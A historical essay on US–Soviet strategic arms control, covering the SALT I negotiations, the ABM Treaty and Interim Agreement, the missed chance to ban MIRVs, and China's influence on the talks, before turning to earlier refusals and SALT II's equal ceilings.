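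Soviet thinking changed as well. Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, writes that the Americans needed some time to persuade Moscow that defences spur the building of offensive weapons, a view he credits to Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson. By November 1971 a Soviet negotiator, Aleksandr Shchukin, was proposing that the treaty rule out any defence of a country's whole territory. Smith took this as evidence that Moscow now accepted mutual deterrence. The American delegation also thought the proposal might be tactical, a way to substitute a broad promise for the detailed limits on radars and future weapons that Washington wanted.

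### Two defence sites, then one

By September 1971 the delegations had a joint draft of the ABM Treaty, with brackets around the passages in dispute. They had already agreed on much of it. The treaty would last indefinitely, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Neither would develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

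Small informal meetings, usually of two men from each side, dealt with many of the remaining disputed passages. One of their hardest problems was how to restrict defences that nobody had yet invented, such as laser interceptors. Shchukin objected that no serious treaty had ever banned something unknown. The group eventually moved the matter into an agreed statement outside the treaty's main text, and two of the negotiators settled nearly all of its wording by telephone on 1 February 1972. A third delegation would have disputed passages of its own, and each private compromise would have needed its consent too.

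The number of defence sites took longer to settle. In September 1971 the Soviets wanted each country to have one site to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field. The Americans wanted each country to choose between defending its capital and defending two missile fields. In April 1972, on the flight back from the delegations' ski trip to Lapland, the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet colleagues sketched a compromise very close to the earlier Soviet position. About a week later Brezhnev read it to Kissinger, who was in Moscow on a secret visit, and presented it as an American idea. Kissinger was irritated but accepted it.

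The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites, each with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The treaty text at CVCE, an online archive of European history, confines the capital's defences to a 150-kilometre radius. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) adds that the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not merge into a regional defence. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

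Congress would not pay to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field. At another Moscow summit in 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev cut the allowance from two sites each to one. The Soviet Union kept Moscow's defences, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

Burr's documents suggest that Washington gave up little of military value in the ABM Treaty. In January 1971 Kissinger's staff estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat they expected in 1979, a four-site Safeguard system would save only about ten more missiles than no defence. That August Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites he was demanding. The treaty would have been much harder to reach if either side had thought its defences would work.

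### Unequal ceilings on missiles

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union higher numbers than the United States. The land-based and starting submarine figures below come from *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), and the higher submarine limits come from the agreement's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
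|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| SLBM launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most SLBM launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each country could exceed its starting number of submarine missile launchers only by retiring older launchers. The United States could reach 710 by giving up 54 old ICBMs (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and the Soviet Union could reach 950 by dismantling older ICBM or submarine launchers.

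The starting totals were 1,710 American launchers and 2,347 Soviet ones, but the agreement did not count bombers or warheads. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles about 3,700. Neither the launcher count nor the warhead count alone describes the balance. Even with only one ratio to settle, the two governments reached agreement by counting launchers and leaving out weapons in which the United States was ahead.

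Washington also gave up little by agreeing to the freeze. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared in Kissinger's office, records that the United States had no active programme for submarine missiles when the talks began, apart from MIRVs. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62. According to the notes, however, Moscow may not have meant to build more land-based missiles anyway.

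America's allies figured in these calculations, although none of them took part in the talks. Kissinger justified the Soviet lead in submarines partly by pointing to American bases in Western Europe. Days before the signing, Semenov declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines, and that if the allies built more than they already planned, the Soviet Union could add to its own fleet. Smith rejected the claim, and both governments signed with the disagreement on record. They could leave it unresolved because British and French forces were so much smaller than their own.

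The agreement stopped either side from replacing light ICBMs with heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant, which caused trouble later. The Americans announced their own definition, which did not bind Moscow. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-19, which was over 60 percent larger in volume than the missile it replaced. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) cited this to argue that SALT I had done nothing to slow the Soviet build-up. The foundation, a conservative think tank, was arguing against SALT II, but it was right that two parties can understand the same treaty differently.

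### The missed chance to limit MIRVs

The largest omission was MIRVs. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon unrestricted would only divert the arms race into the permitted channels. Some State Department officials agreed. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), an internal memorandum, favoured banning MIRVs and setting very low limits on defences. The two measures would have fitted well, since one of the main arguments for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm Soviet interceptors. If Moscow had only 100 or 200 interceptors, single-warhead missiles could do that.

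In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but only with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The American plan would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had successfully tested a MIRV. The Soviet plan would have let it catch up, and satellites could not have verified the production ban. Neither government tried hard to find a compromise.

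Kieninger blames Nixon and Kissinger, who hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority and misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have them. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if Moscow deployed MIRVs too. The Soviet Union began to deploy them in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. The added warheads made American silos more vulnerable, the danger Washington had wanted SALT to reduce.

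Kissinger later said that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. In 1983 he wrote that Soviet negotiators had ignored American hints about a ban. Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, finds this a bit disingenuous in Arms Control Wonk (2009) and asks why Washington would only hint at something so important. Soviet leaders might have refused even a serious offer, since a ban on testing would have left their country permanently behind.

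The failure to ban MIRVs is strong evidence against the idea that having only two parties is enough for an agreement. In 1970 only the United States and the Soviet Union could build large numbers of MIRVs, so each had only one rival to persuade. But the United States wanted to keep its lead, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept a ban until it had caught up.

### Verification by satellite

The ABM Treaty relied for verification on what diplomats called national technical means, chiefly satellites with cameras and other remote sensors. Article XII, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required each party to check the other with its own equipment. It also barred both from interfering with each other's equipment or deliberately hiding things from it. The Interim Agreement had the same rules. These rules removed the need for inspectors on Soviet territory, which had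 long been an obstacle to arms control.

The phrase was vague because Washington did not officially admit that it photographed the Soviet Union from space. In 1972 the Nixon administration considered admitting it to reassure people that it would catch any cheating, but Kissinger rejected the idea, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*. President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites in 1978.

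The method of verification influenced what the two sides limited. Satellite photographs can show a silo or a submarine under construction, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. A declassified paper released by the NRO, the American agency that ran the satellites, notes that the number of launchers is easier to monitor than the type of warhead on them. This partly explains why SALT I counted launchers. It is a weaker explanation for not limiting MIRVs, because each side could monitor the other's missile tests from a distance.

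Bipolarity made verification simpler because each government had to monitor only one rival's territory and persuade only one other government not to interfere with its satellites.

Photographs can be ambiguous, so the treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts in private. Each sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. The commission could not punish anyone. According to Russian Life (2008), whenever the Americans raised a question, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled their concern.

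The commission could clear up misunderstandings, but it could not force a government to comply with the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty's rule about borders did not allow it. Moscow denied the violation for years and admitted it only in 1989.

### What each government wanted

Nixon cared little about the details. Less than three weeks before the Moscow summit he told Kissinger, in a conversation Kieninger quotes, "I couldn't care less about it." But he cared a great deal about the political value of an agreement. On the tapes he often mentions how much credit John F. Kennedy won for the 1963 test ban, and worries that Rogers and Smith will get the credit for SALT. He was preparing for re-election, the Vietnam War was unpopular, and Congress was turning against Safeguard and defence spending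 in general. Nixon and Kissinger also hoped that a set of agreements would give Soviet leaders a stake in good relations and make them more cautious elsewhere.

Soviet motives are harder to establish, because most of the declassified evidence is American. Nixon believed that civilians in Moscow wanted better relations for economic reasons and that the military resisted, but he was guessing. Even the records of what Soviet officials said need careful reading. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, repeats an old warning that nobody loses the argument in his own account of a conversation.

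Soviet negotiators consistently tried to stop a large American defence, which would make sense if they feared Safeguard. Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, adds that Brezhnev and his colleagues saw better relations with Washington as formal recognition that their country was a superpower. An agreement between two equals offered that recognition in a way that a conference of many states could not.

Sokov also calls arms control a "logical product" of the bipolar system. He argues that after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the superpowers stopped looking for an early victory and prepared for a long competition, which they needed to make safer. But he attributes the improvement in relations in 1969 to conditions inside each country that made the two governments ready to regulate their rivalry. In his account, the United States was overstretched by Vietnam, and the Soviet Union wanted to consolidate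 its gains.

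## How did China shape talks it took no part in?

No Chinese diplomat attended SALT, and in 1970 China had about 75 nuclear warheads to the superpowers' 38,000. American officials still considered China as they planned the talks. In the State Department's published record of SALT I, the Office of the Historian's *Index* lists China for 28 of more than 340 documents. Six of those are about ABM systems and only one is about MIRVs.

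### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China complicated US–Soviet arms control before it had a bomb. In *Imperfect bipolarity*, Veselov (2023) dates these complications to the late 1950s. In October 1957 Moscow promised to share information on designing and making nuclear weapons, but it never sent the most sensitive items, a model bomb and its design documents. In 1958 Moscow proposed a joint radio station in China to communicate with Soviet submarines, and then a joint fleet. Mao Zedong was so angry that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to fly to Beijing to explain.

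In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their nuclear tests. Khrushchev tried to win Mao's support for the suspension in 1959, but a test ban would have kept China from becoming a nuclear power. In January 1960 Beijing announced that it would not observe agreements reached without its participation.

By 1963 President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to consider acting against it with Moscow. In July he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks, to find out how Khrushchev thought China's programme might be stopped, and whether Khrushchev would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and would not discuss it. In September 1964, three weeks before China tested a bomb, Washington sounded out Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who answered that Moscow took a Chinese bomb for granted.

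The superpowers and Britain could sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty without China because they had already tested hundreds of weapons and could keep testing underground. A Chinese bomb would not soon threaten either superpower's ability to retaliate. Joint action to stop China from building one was much harder to arrange, even though both superpowers disliked the prospect.

The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 was a more successful attempt to manage other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the disarmament conference in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. The treaty recognised only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. These included China, which had no part in writing the treaty and did not join until 1992.

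China's bomb gave neighbours such as India a reason to want their own. In June 1968 the superpowers and Britain therefore backed a Security Council resolution that promised help to non-nuclear states facing nuclear threats. Veselov considers China and the growing parity between the superpowers among the main reasons for the whole effort against proliferation.

The treaty also obliged its nuclear members to negotiate an end to their own arms race. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon discuss limits on missiles. Their shared interest in restraining other countries thus helped bring them to SALT.

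### A missile defence against China

On 18 September 1967, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara spent most of a speech in San Francisco arguing that a heavy missile defence against the Soviet Union would only prompt Moscow to add warheads. He then announced a light system, Sentinel, to protect American cities from China.

McNamara expected China to have its first intercontinental missiles in the early 1970s. He thought Chinese leaders would know that attacking the United States meant their destruction, but that they might miscalculate. He believed a thin missile defence, costing about $5 billion, could stop a small, simple attack, though he called the grounds for building it "marginal".

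China had tested a hydrogen bomb that June, so the worry had some basis. But Johnson also faced an election in 1968, and Congress and the military were pressing him to match the Soviet defences around Moscow. An anti-Chinese system let the administration build some defence without accepting the arguments for a heavy one. The expected threat was also slow to arrive, since China did not test an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980.

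Sentinel shows how a weak third power can disturb the balance between two strong ones. The plan called for roughly 700 interceptors, about as many as the Soviet Union then had ICBMs. At two extra warheads per interceptor, as in the earlier example, Soviet planners would have wanted 1,400 more warheads because of a system aimed at China. In practice, they might have needed far fewer, since a thin defence spread over a continent is easy to overwhelm at any one point. But they also had to consider that the same radars could later guide many more interceptors.

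Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969 and moved most of the defence against China to a later phase. In the summer of 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee refused to pay for that phase, which left only the sites protecting missile silos.

### The border fighting of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and more clashes followed that summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked an American diplomat over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. A month later Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with ties to the KGB, hinted at such a strike in a London newspaper.

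Moscow may have been considering an attack, or it may have wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. The two governments did open border talks on 20 October. Washington gave Davydov no encouragement, and Nixon had already told his advisers that a crushing Chinese defeat would harm American interests. Six years earlier, Kennedy had asked about action against China's bomb, and Khrushchev had brushed him off. Both superpowers worried about China, but they never wanted to act against it at the same time.

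Moscow declared itself ready for SALT in January, before the border fighting with China, so the fighting does not explain its initial willingness to negotiate. Nixon held back at that point. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, he wanted to approach China first, and he did not want talks to limit his freedom to develop missile defences and MIRVs. When Washington finally offered to begin in June, Moscow took four months to answer, during the worst of the border crisis. On the day the border talks opened, Dobrynin told Nixon that his government was ready to start SALT.

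### The proposal for joint action against a "provocative attack"

SALT negotiators used the phrase "provocative attack" for an attack by a third country that might draw the superpowers into war with each other. If a single missile hit an American city, for example, Washington might blame Moscow before anyone knew who had fired it.

This worry was reasonable. On 27 April 1970 Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, remarked that missiles might already have left their silos by the time an attacker's warheads arrived. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), a paper by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), reports that Smith, his American counterpart, then asked whether a government should launch its missiles in response to warning systems that could be wrong. According to the paper, a Soviet general was annoyed that he had raised the matter, and claimed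 that Soviet forces had taken their training doctrine from American manuals. Semenov replied that his remark had nothing to do with accidental, unauthorised or provocative launches. But if either side was prepared to fire on warning alone, a third country's missile could start a war between them within minutes.

Semenov had called on 30 April for measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, and for measures to reduce the risk that a provocative attack "by a third party" would start a war. His only concrete proposal was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, according to Smith's summary in a note to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1970). ACDA records that the Americans drafted a reply, but Washington had them remove any suggestion that the two countries might set up joint systems to deal with accidental launches. Washington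 was therefore already wary of joint arrangements two months before Semenov made his boldest offer.

In June Kissinger discussed the talks with Dobrynin on the presidential yacht and reported to Nixon that the Soviets wanted a limited agreement restricting ABM systems to defence against third countries. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that Nixon underlined this sentence and wrote beside it "very significant! China. Phase II". Phase II was the part of Safeguard that would defend cities against China. Nixon evidently saw that Moscow might accept an American defence against China if it was too small to matter against the Soviet Union.

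Early in July, Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert in Vienna. According to later American accounts, it proposed that if either government discovered a third country planning a provocative attack, the two would act together to prevent it or, if they were too late, retaliate together against that country.

Kissinger discussed the note with Dobrynin on 9 July. His record of the meeting, published by the Office of the Historian, shows that he read it as "almost" an offer of alliance against any country that committed provocative acts. He had no great objection to technical arrangements for notifying each other of accidents, but he thought the political part would significantly change the postwar international order.

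Dobrynin backed down at once. He said that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had doubted it was wise because people might read too much into it, and that Moscow could drop it. But he also said that the major political fact for his government was an agreement on provocative attack, whatever happened to individual clauses. The delegation may have drafted the clause clumsily, or Dobrynin may have been disowning a serious offer that had gone badly. Neither man mentioned China in this part of the conversation.

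Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had read Semenov's text with great care and thought a matter of such political importance belonged at a higher level than SALT. He then again raised his April suggestion of a special procedure to settle fundamental issues. Dobrynin avoided the subject and offered to discuss the Middle East. Kissinger seems to have been using the Soviet proposal to try to get the wider political talks he wanted, while keeping the proposal out of the arms negotiations.

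Washington had good reasons to reject joint action. An agreement with Moscow to punish China would have come close to permitting the Soviet strike that Davydov had asked about, just as Nixon was trying to approach Beijing. The wording could also have covered Britain and France, America's nuclear-armed allies. And either superpower could have decided for itself what counted as a provocation, then invoked the promise.

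### What survived in 1971 and 1973

The two governments kept the technical part of the idea. On 30 September 1971 they signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use of its weapons. Each would also warn the other immediately if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. Such incidents could involve a third country's weapon, but the signatories promised only to share information and avoid misunderstandings, not to act against anyone.

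The political part returned in the spring of 1972, when Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Such a promise would have weakened the American guarantee to Western Europe and left Moscow free to use nuclear weapons against China. At the Moscow summit in May, the two governments settled for a statement of basic principles. In the text published by the United Nations, they claimed no special rights in world affairs and declared that their relations were not directed against third countries.

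Washington told Beijing about the proposal. In September 1972 Chinese diplomats in New York delivered a note, listed by the Office of the Historian, giving their government's views on it. The Chinese objected to any such agreement, whether the two superpowers signed it or all the nuclear powers did, so including China in the talks would not have met their objection.

Kissinger and his colleagues spent a year turning Brezhnev's proposal into the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973. It required the two governments to consult urgently if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seemed to risk nuclear war. It also preserved their obligations to allies and the right of self-defence.

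An American paper released by the CIA sets out Washington's aims. One was to word the agreement so that if Moscow broke it, the United States could cite the breach to justify resisting Soviet attempts at hegemony. Another was to avoid any impression of a condominium, or joint superpower rule over other countries. Semenov had offered joint action against third countries, but the agreed text was one Washington could use to defend a third country against Moscow.

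Beijing remained suspicious. *China, June 1973–September 1974* records that Kissinger told a Chinese envoy the United States did not need this agreement to share hegemony with Moscow, since it had received "many offers without an agreement". He and Nixon also suggested a parallel accord in which Washington and Beijing would consult each other before any negotiation that could affect the other. The Chinese government turned it down because it did not want the superpowers to manage its security, even when one of them offered it equal treatment.

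### The opening to Beijing and the delay of SALT II

During the 1960s the State Department regularly gave Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, detailed records of the talks between American and Chinese diplomats in Warsaw, hoping to calm Soviet suspicions. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, described the practice in a December 1969 memorandum in *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*.

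By 1972 the United States was giving China information about its talks with the Soviet Union. On 26 April, two days after Kissinger returned from a secret trip to Moscow, his deputy, Haig, briefed the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations on what Kissinger had discussed there. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* records the meeting.

This was part of what writers call triangular diplomacy. Nixon tried to keep better relations with both communist powers than they had with each other, so that each would have a reason to seek Washington's favor. In July 1970 he told a television interviewer that the Sino-Soviet dispute could make Moscow more manageable. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing a year later, and on 15 July 1971 Nixon announced that he would go himself, which he did in February 1972.

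The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) argues that this diplomacy left Soviet leaders worried and eager for a summit. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's legacy, but its claim is consistent with Brezhnev's decision to receive Nixon in May 1972, only two weeks after the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Brezhnev had other reasons to go ahead, including West German treaties with Moscow and Warsaw that the parliament in Bonn was about to vote on.

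The American relationship with China later slowed the SALT II arms treaty. On 15 December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States and China would establish full diplomatic relations on 1 January. The following week his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva, expecting to finish the treaty. Gromyko raised new difficulties, and the summit Carter had hoped to hold in January slipped to June. In the meantime, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping toured the United States and, within two weeks of going home, sent his army into Vietnam.

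Vance blamed the timing of the announcement for much of the delay. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had pushed for closer relations with Beijing, disagreed. The negotiators would have needed some of that time anyway to settle their differences over cruise missiles and the coding of data from missile tests. When Carter and Brezhnev met in Vienna, they signed the treaty but agreed on little else. The Reagan Library's *United States-Soviet Summits, 1972-1979*, a State Department study, calls their discussions a "verbal stalemate".

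### How much did China matter?

China was probably too weak to affect the number of offensive weapons that SALT I allowed. In 1972 it had no missile that could reach Moscow or the American mainland. The ceilings on offensive missiles made no explicit allowance for China, and neither superpower needed its consent to sign or keep the agreements. Waltz argued that even China's break with the Soviet Union had done little to change the balance between the superpowers, which he took as a sign of how far ahead of everyone else they were.

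A second possibility is that fear of a Chinese–American partnership pushed Moscow to settle. The dates support this only in part.

| Date | Relations with China | US–Soviet arms talks |
|---|---|---|
| January 1969 | The border fighting has not yet begun | Moscow declares itself ready for talks |
| June 1969 | Border crisis continues | Washington offers to begin |
| October 1969 | Sino-Soviet border talks open | Moscow accepts |
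| May 1971 | Washington and Beijing exchange secret messages | Breakthrough on linking defences and missiles |
| July 1971 | Nixon announces his trip to Beijing | Talks continue in Helsinki |
| September–October 1971 | Kissinger prepares a second visit | Accident agreement; the two governments announce a summit |
| February–May 1972 | Nixon visits Beijing | SALT I |
| December 1978–June 1979 | Full US–Chinese relations | SALT II slips by about five months |

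The central SALT bargain came two months before Nixon announced his trip to China, so the announcement can't have caused it, though Soviet leaders knew about the Warsaw talks and might have anticipated a rapprochement. After the announcement in July 1971, Moscow moved faster on the summit, and a summit needed agreements for the leaders to sign. China therefore probably affected the timing more than the terms. In 1978 closer American ties with China slowed the talks instead, so it is hard to treat Chinese pressure as a dependable aid to arms control.

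The evidence about Soviet fears of China is also lopsided. Kissinger later noticed that Dobrynin's reports of their meetings showed much less Soviet concern about China than his own did. Kissinger believed in triangular diplomacy and may have heard worry because he expected it. Dobrynin had little reason to tell Moscow that he had shown any to an American.

China's influence on the terms is clearest in missile defence, where it may have given each government a reason to keep at least a small system. The limited agreement Moscow had in mind allowed defences against third countries, and in 1970 the Soviets preferred defending only the capitals to having no defences. The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors around Moscow, enough to engage at most 50 warheads if two were fired at each. Such a defence was nearly worthless against thousands of American warheads, but it might have stopped a small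 Chinese attack.

American officials used a similar argument at home. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, from May 1972, recommends a defence of Washington partly as protection against small and accidental attacks. By reusing parts meant for a missile field in Montana, the government could build it for only about $100 million more than the Montana site. After Congress rejected that plan and closed the Grand Forks site, the United States had no defence against Chinese missiles, even once they could reach it. The minimum defence was therefore a preference that politics could override. China is only one possible Soviet motive for keeping some defences, because Moscow had already paid for its own and would have had to dismantle them under a complete ban.

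Veselov uses the term "imperfect bipolarity" for a world in which the superpowers always had to reckon with a third force. He singles out China rather than Britain, which had tested a bomb 12 years before China did, because Britain had largely merged its nuclear forces with America's. His cases end in 1968, but much of the SALT record follows the same pattern. The term describes superpower policymaking better than plain "bipolarity" does. It adds little as a measure of power, since two countries still owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, and Waltz never claimed that the rest of the world had no influence.

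The term "bipolarity" would be more useful if it specified when a third power matters. China could not have changed the Soviet or American ceiling on ICBMs by building 20 more missiles. But 20 missiles were enough to make a defence of 100 interceptors look worthwhile, and a large enough defence against China would have undone the US–Soviet bargain.

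## If the world stayed bipolar, why did arms control come and go?

The United States and the Soviet Union remained the two strongest powers from 1946 to 1989. For more than two decades they failed to limit their long-range forces. They capped their missiles in 1972, signed a second set of limits in 1979 that never took effect, and ratified nothing further on nuclear forces until the INF Treaty. Because bipolarity hardly changed, it can't by itself explain results that changed so much. It didn't guarantee a cap in the 1950s or prevent one in 1972.

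Samuel Huntington (1958) argued in *Arms Races* that the pressure to race is greatest when two states or blocs direct their main grievances at each other, because no uncommitted great power is left to recruit as an ally and each side has to build up its own forces. If so, bipolarity would explain why the superpowers raced, but something else would have to explain why they sometimes stopped.

### Four refusals, 1946 to 1967

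In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have cut its stockpile in stages, each following a further step in international control. Moscow wanted a ban on the bomb first. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for a violation. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

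In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved an offer of permanent international inspection, so his diplomats did not oppose inspection outright. But Andrei Gromyko, who had answered Baruch at the UN, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko added, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The case tests the two-party claim imperfectly, since twelve governments sat on the UN commission and only one had a bomb. Still, ten of them voted together, so the deadlock was between Washington and Moscow.

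In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, called Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, objected. In October Washington offered to include other countries, which would have brought in American bases abroad, and in March 1956 it suggested a trial over a strip of each country 300 miles long and 100 miles wide. Moscow turned down both offers. The exchange would have been uneven because the United States was already an open country, while secrecy helped the Soviet Union hide how few long-range bombers it had.

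In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson offered to explore a freeze on the numbers and kinds of strategic planes and missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that in the same month Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was describing an American force so superior that it could ensure the destruction of the Soviet Union and China together. A freeze would have preserved that lead. Moscow also complained that the proposal left room for a planned NATO nuclear force and required too much inspection. Hansard (1964) records a British minister telling Parliament in July that there had been no progress because the Russians would not accept the proposal. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years concluded that Moscow was unwilling to accept measures that preserved American superiority.

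Johnson tried again in January 1967, writing to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks on a stable balance that each country could verify largely by its own means. Gromyko, now foreign minister, replied that Washington was using "stability" as an excuse to preserve its advantage. In June Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, shortly after the Arab–Israeli war. According to a record of their lunch published by the Office of the Historian, Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin thought the Americans wanted to discuss only defences, and Johnson had to tell him again that they meant offensive weapons too. Kosygin then said he could bring a delegation of experts, but saw little chance of progress while the United States was fighting in Vietnam and the Middle East remained unsettled.

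### The invasion that delayed SALT

By the summer of 1968 Moscow had changed its mind. On 20 August Kosygin proposed that arms talks open in Geneva on 30 September, and the White House planned to announce a summit the next day. That night Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the announcement. The talks opened more than a year later, in November 1969.

A crisis inside the Soviet bloc was enough to stop the talks that the two governments had just agreed to hold, even though the balance of power, the missile totals, the satellites and the cost of weapons did not change overnight on 20 August.

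American politics prolonged the delay. According to a summary by the Office of the Historian, Johnson still wanted a summit that autumn, and in mid-November his national security adviser reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". But Nixon, who had just won the election, let Moscow know he seriously objected to a late summit, and by 11 December the White House had lost interest.

The position Johnson had approved for planning in August resembled SALT I in several ways. It would have frozen land-based launchers and missile submarines, limited both countries to the same number of ABM launchers, and left MIRVs alone. It would also have banned mobile land-based missiles. Moscow never had to answer it, so it is unknown whether an agreement was possible in 1968. The Soviet Union then had fewer ICBMs than the United States and was adding some 200 a year, which is one reason to doubt it.

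### From equal ceilings to an unratified treaty

SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences, wanted to prevent a repeat. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35, and Congress included it in the law approving the Interim Agreement, reprinted as the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973). A conservative article of the time, *The Aftermath of SALT*, argued that the Senate now had enough votes to block a permanent agreement on similar terms.

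The amendment mattered because the next agreement was to be a treaty, which needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, records that Nixon let Jackson choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

Equality was hard to define. In 1972 the United States had about 2,200 strategic missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union about 2,500. Kissinger's committee considered a common ceiling at the American level, at the Soviet level, or at about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be easiest to negotiate, presumably because Moscow would have to give up almost nothing. The Pentagon was more worried about throw weight, the load a missile can carry towards its targets. Soviet missiles could carry much more, so equal numbers would not remove the danger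 to American silos.

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Moscow dropped its demand to count American aircraft in Europe and British and French forces. Firmage and Henry calculated in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the Soviet Union could still go from 1,410 warheads on its silo-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985 without breaking the agreement.

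Even these loose limits took almost five years to become a treaty. The two governments argued over American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed much deeper cuts, but according to *SALT Treaties* the proposal failed because it abandoned the basis agreed at Vladivostok. The opening to China then delayed the talks by several more months.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty text published by the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* commits both countries to "the principle of equality and equal security". Its main ceilings applied equally to each side:

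| Weapons | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| All strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| All MIRVed ballistic missiles | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

When they signed, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504. To reach 2,250, Washington would have had to remove 33 and Moscow 254. The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry. But Moscow could keep 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles while Washington had none, and opponents raised this throughout the Senate's hearings.

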